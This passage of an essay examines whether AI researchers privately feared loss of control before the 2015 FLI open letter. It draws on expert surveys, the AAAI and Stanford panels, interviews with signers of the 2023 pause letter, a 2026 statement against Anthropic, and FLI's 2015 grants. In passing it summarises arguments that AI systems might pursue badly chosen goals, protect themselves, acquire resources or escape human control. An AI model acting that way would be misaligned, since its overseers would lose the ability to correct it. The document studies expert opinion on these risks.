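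Müller and Bostrom also obtained unpublished votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. When the organisers asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 voters said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen. By 2013 the typical researcher among the most cited gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2050. The two questions are different, since a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of a mind. But if researchers did come to expect such machines sooner, some of the concern in 2013 was fairly new, because those who had voted "never" in 2006 had no fear of superhuman machines to hide.

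### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review arguing that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. His evidence was an anonymous poll that AAAI had sent on his behalf that March to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for long records of important work in AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll's only question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The poll used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

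Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few of the people who should know saw AI as a threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that he had asked about timing, not about a threat, and had treated a distant date as a lack of concern. Russell had taken part in the poll himself and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect wrongly counted him among the unworried. Bostrom would have been in the same position, since he thought the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates.

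On the same basis, Dafoe and Russell argued that Bostrom's book did not depend on superintelligence being close, and that by Etzioni's reasoning people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni had complained that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity might become cheap. They also said that Bostrom had already asked the right people the right question. More than half of the most-cited researchers who replied to him had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more.

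Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he had also apologised to Bostrom privately. He said that all three agreed that scientists should judge claims about risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the remaining differences, he wrote only that "time will tell". He did not answer the objection that his question was about dates.

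Dafoe and Russell were right about this. Etzioni's poll has the same weakness as the letter, because people with opposite views could give the same answer. LeCun, who thought human-level AI perhaps hopelessly difficult, could have given the same answer as Russell. Two advocates of research on AI risk had already distinguished timing from risk before the poll, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They explained that they wanted to start early because making AI safe would probably take several decades, not because they expected human-level AI soon.

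Dafoe and Russell also claimed too much in places in their reply. They wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. But Etzioni's survey gave the fellows no option for "possibly" or "I don't know", so a fellow who doubted superintelligence but would not rule it out had to choose "more than 25 years". They also described Bostrom's survey as a survey of the 100 most-cited researchers without mentioning that 29 had replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people.

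People still often feel calm about a risk because they think it is distant, whether or not that is a good reason. More than nine in ten of the fellows thought superintelligence was over 25 years away or impossible, so many of them could have been sincerely unworried for the reason Ng gave, without any pressure from colleagues. The poll does not show how many were.

### Authors at the main machine learning conferences

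A larger survey from the same year did cover risk. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues wrote to the 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now called NeurIPS) and ICML, the two main machine learning conferences, and received 352 replies (about 21%). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the results. Like Müller and Bostrom, Grace's team asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes. The median probability was 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome (the survey's example was human extinction), 10% for a bad one, and 20% and 25% for the two good ones.

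The researchers then read a short argument by Russell that was much more specific than anything in the letter. Like the priorities document, it discusses badly chosen goals and systems that protect themselves and acquire resources. Russell adds that if a system's goal leaves out something people care about, the system may push that thing to an extreme to better achieve its goal.

Grace's team asked whether Russell's argument points at an important problem. Eleven percent said it was not a real problem, and 19% said it was real but not important. Another 31% called it moderately important, 34% very important, and 5% among the most important problems in the field. So about 70% thought Russell had identified a problem that was at least moderately important.

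They also asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI. Of the respondents, 22% answered "much less valuable" and 41% "less valuable". Another 28% thought it as valuable as other problems, and about 8% thought it more valuable.

The two sets of answers together are more informative than the letter's signatures. An anonymous questionnaire more than a year after the letter gave researchers a good opportunity to admit a serious hidden fear, but few gave answers that suggested one. Most did not dismiss the subject either. They typically thought that Russell had a point but that other work should come first, which is close to LeCun's longer answer about the singularity.

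The 63% who thought the work less valuable may include some worried people. A researcher could fear loss of control and still believe that nobody can usefully study it until AI systems look more like the dangerous ones. The answers on importance have a different weakness, because people who read a sensible-looking argument by a famous colleague may agree with it on the spot, even if they had never considered it before. Some of the 70% could have been in the same position as Krueger's labmates in Montreal until they received the questionnaire.

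In the same survey, 49% thought that AI safety research should have higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), reports that the figure was 68% in a survey three years later. In September and October 2019, they wrote to 3,030 people, mainly authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire.

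The increase is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the definition of safety research had changed. In 2016 it meant work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities, and the examples included research on long-term existential risks. In 2019 it meant making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend. As with the letter, the milder wording was likely to attract more agreement, because hardly anyone who builds AI would object to those goals.

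Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years. One was making sure that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Researchers rated this as less important than the American public did in a 2018 survey. The researchers gave higher ratings than the public to some problems that are more concrete, such as bias in criminal justice and the safety of self-driving cars.

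### Whether researchers misjudged one another

None of these surveys can detect pluralistic ignorance, because their organisers did not ask respondents what they thought their colleagues believed. A group of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, asked this in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, modelled their NLP Community Metasurvey on surveys of philosophers. They wanted answers from people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. They counted 6,323 such people, of whom 327 (about 5%) took part. For each of about 30 statements, respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option, or explain why they could not answer. They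 then predicted what percentage of qualifying researchers would agree, choosing one of five ranges such as 20–40%.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI), with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
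| Recent large-scale machine learning is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Larger versions of existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should give more priority to insights from neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

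About a third of NLP researchers in 2022 thought a catastrophe plausible, and their average prediction of that share was one percentage point too high. On the importance of AGI, their average prediction was two points too low. Both errors are tiny, unlike the widespread underestimation in the Saudi experiment, so these researchers were not a worried majority whose members each felt alone.

The last two rows make this result more convincing, because they show that the method could find large errors. Respondents badly overestimated their colleagues' faith in bigger models, probably because people with that faith were prominent on social media. They also underestimated by 16 points the share who expected AI to transform society. So there was some hidden agreement about the scale of AI's effects, but not about the danger.

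The average prediction can be accurate even when many individual predictions are wrong. In a longer version from 2022, Michael and colleagues report that respondents' predictions across the whole survey were off by about 20 points on average, partly because the ranges were wide. The few who said they were completely confident did slightly worse than everyone else. So some people who thought a catastrophe plausible may have believed that almost nobody agreed with them, while others may have overestimated the agreement by as much.

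People who don't know what their colleagues think may also choose the middle range, which pulls the average towards 50%. If, hypothetically, 30% of respondents did this on the question about catastrophe, the others would have predicted about 31% on average. That would be an underestimate of five points, a small case of pluralistic ignorance.

The survey's date, 2022, is a more serious limitation. Researchers would probably have judged each other's views about as well as these did whether the 2015 letter had ended a period of pluralistic ignorance or there had never been one. Half of the respondents had published their first NLP research in 2015 or later, so many of them were not yet working in the field when the letter appeared. Asking the same pair of questions in 2014 could have done much to settle the dispute.

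It is also unclear what the 36% had in mind, and the question about catastrophe drew many complaints. Some respondents said they would have agreed with something less extreme than nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues think the figure understates serious concern about AI. Others objected that AI systems do not make decisions, since people choose the data and the uses. In *Survey of NLP Researchers*, one of the organisers adds that people read the statement in very different ways. Some imagined a system that launches weapons because it fails in an unfamiliar situation, which is closer to an accident than to a machine resisting correction. A reader commented there that "plausible" could mean a chance of at least 1%, or only that the story would work in a film.

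Respondents still had some social motives even though they were anonymous. Michael and colleagues suggest treating the answers as something between beliefs and "signaling behavior", because a respondent may agree with a statement to side with a familiar camp. They argue that the same problem affects the predictions, so comparing them with the answers is still meaningful.

### What later surveys add

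Grace's team repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two and drew 2,778 replies, about 15% of the people contacted. The results first appeared in January 2024. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), reports that, depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

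These answers show when opinions changed, though they aren't direct evidence of what researchers thought in 2015. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, and in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it was 2047. Since the forecast barely moved between 2016 and 2022, people who became alarmed in 2023 may have been reacting to new systems rather than revealing what they had thought all along.

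Researchers' answers about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level hardly changed between the surveys before and after the 2015 letter. In 2013, the most-cited researchers gave a median chance of 5% that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of that point, and 50% within 30 years. Researchers with papers at AI conferences gave 10% and 50% in 2016, and 10% and 60% in 2022 and 2023. The surveys differed in wording and in the groups they sampled, so small changes mean nothing, but the results give no sign that the letter, or anything else in 2015, persuaded the field to expect an intelligence explosion.

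In 2023, about 54% of the AI researchers surveyed said the problem in Russell's argument was very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016. Even then, most did not think working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find the reasons behind such disagreements in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and estimates range from effectively zero (LeCun) to 99% (Yampolskiy). Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Russell's point about self-protection and resources. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

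Some of them surely knew the idea without knowing its name. Even so, much of the field had apparently not studied this reasoning ten years after the priorities document set it out. Researchers are unlikely to have known the argument better in 2015, when far fewer people were discussing it. This supports Krueger's recollection that most of his colleagues had not thought about the danger, and it makes it less likely that many researchers secretly feared loss of control.

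### How wording changed the answers

The 2023 survey shows how unsettled these opinions are. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines would do so in every occupation. Occupations are more or less made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the forecasts for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

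The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, their answers gave a forecast of 17 years. When others were asked for the chance at fixed dates, their answers implied 34 years.

Answers about extinction were similarly inconsistent. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A different group, chosen at random, was asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and gave a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Describing how the disaster would happen probably made it easier to imagine.

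People with firm beliefs do not usually double their estimate because of a few extra words, so many respondents were probably making up their minds as they read. A questionnaire gets answers even from people who had no opinion the day before, and a belief formed while answering it cannot have been a hidden worry. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks its panel of AI experts a more precise question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes it as asking for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

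### Who did not answer

Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey responded, so the share of all those invited who would have put the chance of extinction at 10% or more could be as low as 6%, if none of the nonrespondents would have, or as high as 93%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are very unlikely, but researchers who find the subject silly have an obvious reason not to reply, as Dreyfus did.

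Grace's team tried to reduce this problem. The opening page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a study of progress in the field and does not mention danger, so people's views on risk gave them less reason to take part or refuse. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023. That is reassuring about traits outsiders can look up, such as place of work, but the opinions of people who did not reply are still unknown.

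More replies do not necessarily make a survey more reliable. Grace's *FAQ* contrasts the 2023 survey with one by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53% larger but had a response rate of only 4%. The label "expert" does not guarantee expertise either. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3.9% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) mentions that one of AI Impacts' own staff was invited as an AI expert, although he was not one.

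The shortage of answers from eminent researchers matters most for the dispute about the letter. Zhang and colleagues found that people who answered their survey were, on average, cited less than those who did not. The surveys of conference authors are therefore better evidence about ordinary researchers than about people like Hinton and Bengio. The only survey evidence on the most prominent scientists is the 29 replies to Müller and Bostrom and the 80 to Etzioni, who did not ask about risk.

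The survey organisers' views may have influenced the answers too. Bostrom had warned about AI for years, AI Impacts studies its long-term risks, and Dafoe, who had argued with Etzioni, worked on the 2019 survey. Etzioni wanted to show the fears were exaggerated. A respondent who knew this might have changed an answer out of politeness or irritation, though most conference authors had probably never heard of AI Impacts.

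### The difference between a 5% chance and a worry

In the best-known result from 2016, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. At least half of the respondents therefore put the chance at 5% or more, though few of them can have thought such an outcome the most likely one. Readers often misunderstand this result. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, for example, describes it as 5% of experts predicting an extremely bad outcome.

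The median of 5% doesn't show that researchers were afraid, and the dispute over the letter is about how they felt. Someone can write down 5% without feeling afraid or ever thinking about it again, and many people use the number to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Some people take the median as proof that the field was frightened because 5% is a very high risk by engineering standards. An engineer who gave a bridge a 5% chance of collapsing would close it the same day.

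Many respondents were optimistic about AI but still saw a sizeable risk. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. In the Metasurvey, 23% of respondents agreed both that NLP research would be good for the world and that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. A person with such views could honestly tell a magazine that there was no reason to panic and also sign a letter calling for research.

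Asking people what they would give up is a better test of worry. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers what they would do if their organisation decided to build autonomous weapons. In response, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Saying they would resign is much easier than resigning, but these answers show stronger conviction than a probability does. Zhang and colleagues did not ask what the researchers would give up to prevent loss of control.

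## How other expert panels and open letters compare

If many researchers were already worried before 2015 and lacked only a respectable venue to say so, they should have voiced that worry at other respectable venues too. One such venue was a panel of leading researchers that Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, set up in 2008 to discuss the long-term future of AI. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where FLI held its own conference in 2017.

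### What sceptics had already endorsed

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, counting the chairs, among them Thomas Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng. AAAI asked them to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about AI, and to consider whether the field needed research guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems. The president of the field's main scientific society had put this embarrassing subject on the agenda, so worried members did not have to raise it themselves.

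Horvitz and Selman summarised the panel's discussions that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). One subgroup had reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion. The panelists were sceptical overall that one would happen, and equally sceptical about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup wanted researchers to explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

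Even so, the panelists agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", to help researchers work out how likely and how risky one was. Other subgroups recommended work on privacy, on smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control, and on criminals or governments who might use machine learning in computer viruses. They also asked who should pay when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw. The priorities document covers most of these topics too.

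So six years before FLI's 2015 letter, a group that doubted the danger had endorsed roughly what the letter asked for. Both chairs later signed it, as did Dietterich, Mitchell and Etzioni. At least five eminent members of the group of 25 therefore signed the letter despite the group's sceptical report.

Some of the five may have been in a worried minority in 2009, or may have changed their minds by 2015. "Overall" scepticism leaves room for dissent, and the chairs reported no votes. They had not issued a final report by August 2009, and a book about the singularity reprinted the interim one three years later, as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). But Selman and Etzioni, at least, were still playing down superintelligence in the press after they signed the letter.

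### Stanford's panel and the word "imminent"

Horvitz wanted studies of this kind to continue for a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the Stanford project of that name back to the AAAI panel. The project began in December 2014, a month before the San Juan meeting. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), came out in September 2016. Seventeen people wrote it, mostly AI researchers, with some specialists in law, policy and economics.

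*Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". A blog post of the same name quotes the report's reason, that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future.

People on both sides could accept the finding that there was no imminent threat. In a news article reposted by the company gotcha!, Stuart Russell agreed with it, although he questioned whether the report's outlook was too rosy. Max Tegmark objected to a different claim, that superhuman robots were probably impossible, which he said some AI researchers considered too pessimistic. Like the poll of AAAI fellows by Etzioni, who co-wrote the report, the finding is about timing, so we can't tell from it whether he and his co-authors had fears about the longer term.

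The Stanford panel's choice of subjects is more informative. Its report came out twenty months after the 2015 letter, when researchers could supposedly speak more freely, and was organised around eight areas of life, such as transportation, health care and entertainment. Loss of control was not one of the eight, but the panel was asked to study life in cities up to 2030, so a researcher who expected trouble in 2070 had no obvious place to mention it.

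The two panels and the 2015 letter came about in quite different ways.

| | AAAI panel | Stanford panel | The 2015 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convened by | The president of AAAI | A standing committee at a Stanford project descended from the AAAI panel | FLI, which exists to reduce large-scale risks |
| People involved | 25 members, nearly all prominent AI researchers | 17 authors from AI, law, policy and economics | About 80 guests in San Juan, then anyone who wished to sign |
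| Question | Which anxieties about the future of AI are realistic? | How might AI affect city life by 2030? | Do you support research on robust and beneficial AI? |
| How the text came about | The two chairs summarised months of discussion | The members wrote a joint report | A few people drafted it, and others could sign it or not |

Only AAAI asked directly whether the fears were realistic, so its panel's answer, despite the panel's faults, is better evidence of what prominent researchers thought about loss of control than the letter's signatures. The Stanford report adds less than a second panel normally would, because Etzioni, Peter Stone, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe sat on both panels.

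### Whether the panels were herding too

A believer in latent concern can reply, with some justification, that the AAAI panelists were as subject to herding as everyone else. Horvitz and Selman wrote that some panelists saw a sense of urgency among non-experts, and they mentioned a book and a forthcoming film called "The Singularity is Near". Researchers who had lived through several cycles of hype had reason to want to look calm. Also, 25 colleagues who talk for months under their own names are in much the same position as the students in the smoke-filled room, each watching how the others react.

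The panel's membership is a better argument. The panel did not include Russell or anyone from MIRI. In Granovetter's terms, it may have lacked anyone willing to speak first, whereas the San Juan conference had many such people.

But anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim that researchers had lacked a respectable venue, because AAAI was much more respectable than FLI, which was less than a year old when it met in San Juan. FLI added a large group of people who believed in the danger and would say so. Their presence may have freed worried colleagues to speak, but it could just as easily have persuaded unworried ones or pressured sceptics to keep quiet. Someone who attributes the shared scepticism of 2009 to herding needs a reason not to explain the shared concern of 2015 the same way.

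Anonymous survey answers from the same period are a partial check on whether the panelists were hiding serious alarm. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave, on average, an 8% chance of an existential catastrophe if high-level machine intelligence ever arrived. Someone who doubted that it would arrive soon could give that answer and still call themselves sceptical overall. If the panelists had been hiding serious alarm, their peers' private answers would probably have differed more from the panel's public report, but 29 replies are too few to rule that out.

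The panel probably made any hidden worry harder to voice. According to the programme of IJCAI (2009), Dietterich, Mitchell and four other panelists presented highlights of the study in Pasadena that July. If they reported the panel's scepticism there, as the chairs did in writing a month later, a worried student in the audience would have learned that the field's leaders were comfortable and known that everyone else in the room had heard the same thing.

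### Whether AI had changed by 2015

Perhaps the panelists were right to be calm in 2009 and researchers were right to be more concerned in 2015, because AI had improved so much in between. Selman, who knew both groups, thought something like this. His slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, have the same title as the San Juan session where he spoke. In them he describes the AAAI panel as favouring careful study without much urgency. The panelists had found the warnings, which came from outside the field, alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, the sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers".

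He gave machine perception as the main reason. For decades researchers had developed methods for reasoning and planning that assumed something else would supply a description of the world, but robots could not really see or hear. In Selman's view, even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, drove "blind". Once neural networks began to recognise objects and speech, robots could use those methods in real surroundings, which made half a century of earlier work more valuable.

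The neural networks relied on ideas from the mid-1980s, plus far more data and computing power. Selman said that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. Specialists who have just failed to predict the biggest advance in their subject have good reason to trust their earlier forecasts less.

This is a good explanation of why researchers might have been sincere both times, but it weakens the case for latent concern, because nobody could have hidden in 2009 a worry they acquired in 2013. Not everyone who changed their mind became afraid, either. Selman wrote that more researchers now saw human-level AI as approaching, but that they had reached no consensus on what to do about it. He thought they might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that technologies with many other uses, such as face recognition, would be much harder to restrict.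 He preferred safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate program that monitors it, and saw in them "many interesting research opportunities", which could appeal even to a scientist who wasn't worried about AI.

Selman was trying to get colleagues involved and may have exaggerated how many had changed their minds. But his account fits what Mitchell and Russell said that year about surprising progress, and he was not very worried about superintelligence himself.

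### What signers of the 2023 pause letter said

Signers' motives are better known for a later FLI letter, because two students asked them why they had signed. On 22 March 2023 FLI called for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could reliably control. More than 50,000 people signed within two months. As in 2015, FLI had collected names before publication, this time by approaching hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks in advance.

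Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, and nearly all the early signers with links to MIT, for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course. They offered a half-hour interview or a short online form. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions (26%) and spoke to 21 people, who ranged from retired professors to company directors. They asked signers why they had signed, what they had hoped for and what made them nervous about AI.

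Almost none of these signers had much hope that the pause would happen. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed expected it. Struckman and Kupiec also report that "a large majority" of the signers did not envision the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter, but they give no number.

The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed the letter even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but that its famous signers would give it public impact. One anonymous signer had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that people sign such a document if they agree with it on average.

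These signatories wanted the letter to have an effect. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to get regulators' attention because he thought a thousand signatures alone would make no difference. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted the public's attention. They all thought AI companies were moving too fast, but for varied reasons, including fake news, lost jobs, chatbots that people become attached to, badly paid data workers and the power of a few large firms.

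A few people feared the worst. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards), was among those whose views fell between Koppel's and Vardi's. Barto warned, as Russell had, about systems that pursue a badly chosen goal, but he mostly talked about propaganda and careless engineering. Some people who rejected the apocalypse still worried about control.

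The interviews also show that the earlier hypothetical example overstated how well signing a stark letter indicates fear of losing control of AI. In that example, only 2% of researchers without that fear signed. If a quarter of them had signed because they cared about jobs or fake news, the share of signers who feared loss of control would have fallen from about 86% to a third.

### How far the interviews apply to 2015

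The pause letter asked for much more than the 2015 letter did. It asked companies to stop profitable work and suggested that people might lose control of civilisation. If people signed that without believing in the danger or the remedy, others could have signed a request for useful research without believing in any danger. The 2015 signatories may also have read their letter just as casually, which is another reason not to assume that they had studied the attachment.

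Everyone Struckman and Kupiec heard from was seriously concerned about something, as one would expect of people who called for a pause. The 2015 letter did not select for concern in this way. The interviews therefore give no reason to think that its signers were worried about something other than loss of control, and many may not have been worried at all.

Signers in 2023 also used their letter to attract attention, whereas Selman said the 2015 letter was meant to quieten the press. The 2015 signers were probably more sincere about their request, since a researcher could start on the recommended work the next day, while few people in 2023 thought the companies would stop.

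The sample is small and skewed. Three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute. Of those who did, many had links to Tegmark's university, and all approved what the paper said about them, so an embarrassed signer could have toned down a fear of extinction. But Koppel and a few others expressed that fear openly, and by 2023 it was far less embarrassing than it had been in Krueger's laboratory ten years earlier. The paper's main strength is that the students collected the answers within about two months of the letter, before anyone had much time to revise their account of their motives.

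### One statement, opposed reasons

In November 2026, people who openly disagreed about AI signed the same statement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before shares in the AI company Anthropic began trading. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports about 430 signers by the following evening, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 by 24 November.

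The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. It adds that the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers included AI safety researchers, ethicists, open-source software advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Tegmark signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) promoted the signers' range of views. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), called them a "rare coalition", and its director, Dan Hendrycks, said they disagreed on almost everything.

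Some plainly feared losing control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark accused Anthropic of endangering everyone to enrich itself, and Anthony Aguirre said that self-improving systems would escape human control and threaten billions of lives. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026) that leaders who think superintelligence might destroy humanity have a duty to do everything they can to change the situation, not just race more safely than their competitors.

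An accelerationist can hardly have signed because AI was advancing too quickly, but the wording allows other motives. The statement attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so signers do not have to believe it. Someone who considers the warning false can still object to a company that uses it to win customers and influence. "Self-serving regulation" can also be read in different ways. CAIS complained that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills, while an opponent of regulation could take the phrase to mean rules that would hold back Anthropic's competitors. Commercial motives are also possible, since one signer, Igor Babuschkin, had co-founded the rival company xAI.

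In its announcement, FLI quotes the statement as a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence", but that phrase is missing from the published text. It may come from an earlier draft, so the signers may not all have seen the same wording.

The 2015 letter attracted signatories by being easy to agree with. The 2026 statement opposed a particular company, which probably put off anyone without strong feelings, but neither list of signatories is enough to tell who was worried. Dietterich sat on the AAAI panel in 2009, was the second signatory of the 2015 letter, and signed the 2026 statement. Judging by the three texts alone, he could have moved from scepticism to alarm over those 17 years, or wanted much the same careful research throughout.

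## What signers did in the following years

After January 2015, some signers spent weeks on grant applications, changed their research or left a job, all of which took far more commitment than signing the letter.

### The research grants

Soon after the letter came out, FLI invited researchers to compete for the first part of Musk's $10 million, a round he had capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy's staff had looked through the proposals and thought the reviewers would otherwise have to reject good ones.

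About 300 researchers applied for grants, requesting a total of $105 million, according to the *2015 Annual Report* (2016) of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. The annual report puts the total awarded at $7.1 million and FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts it at $6.5 million, while the sums FLI listed for the 37 winners add up to about $6.7 million. All three figures are less than 7% of the amount requested.

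The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a research centre on AI policy. Four smaller awards paid for conferences and teaching, and the other 32 funded research projects. Five of the project grants went to people listed among the first twenty names on FLI's page for the letter.

| Signer | Project | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning | $342,727 |
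| Francesca Rossi | Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems | $275,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich | Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation | $200,000 |
| Michael Wooldridge | Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research | $125,000 |
| Bart Selman | Scaling-up AI Systems: Insights From Computational Complexity | $24,950 |

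Of these five, only Russell's project is plainly about machines that pursue the wrong goals ("value alignment" means giving a system goals that match what people want). Dietterich wanted learning systems to notice when they meet a situation their designers had not foreseen. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him on these "unknown unknowns", which matter as much to a self-driving car as to a superintelligence. Judging by its title, Selman's small grant concerned the subject he had cited to journalists as a reason to doubt that AI would run away.

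Going by titles and summaries, about a dozen of the 37 awards dealt with loss of control or superintelligence. They included MIRI's work on systems that accept correction and a Swiss laboratory's attempt to keep self-improving machines benevolent. The other winners studied topics such as autonomous weapons, threats to the financial system, and the effect of AI on jobs. One project studied software that writes programs from a short description. Its summary gives the example of a program that is asked for a word beginning with "a" and returns just "a". This is a simple case of a badly specified goal, and someone could want to fix it without fearing for humanity.

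### What the applications show

Applying for a grant means promising to spend years on a subject, so the applications show that a fair number of researchers were ready to do the kind of work the letter recommended, though they were still a minority. The letter had about 8,600 signatures by the end of 2015. If AI researchers made up the same share of its signers as they did of the Asilomar signers, around 2,700 of them worked in the field, and at most one in nine of those researchers can have applied for a grant.

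But a proposal is also a request for money. A computer scientist who had studied anomaly detection for ten years could call it safety research and hope to pay another student. In a review written a year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy, one of the funders, reported growing more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway.

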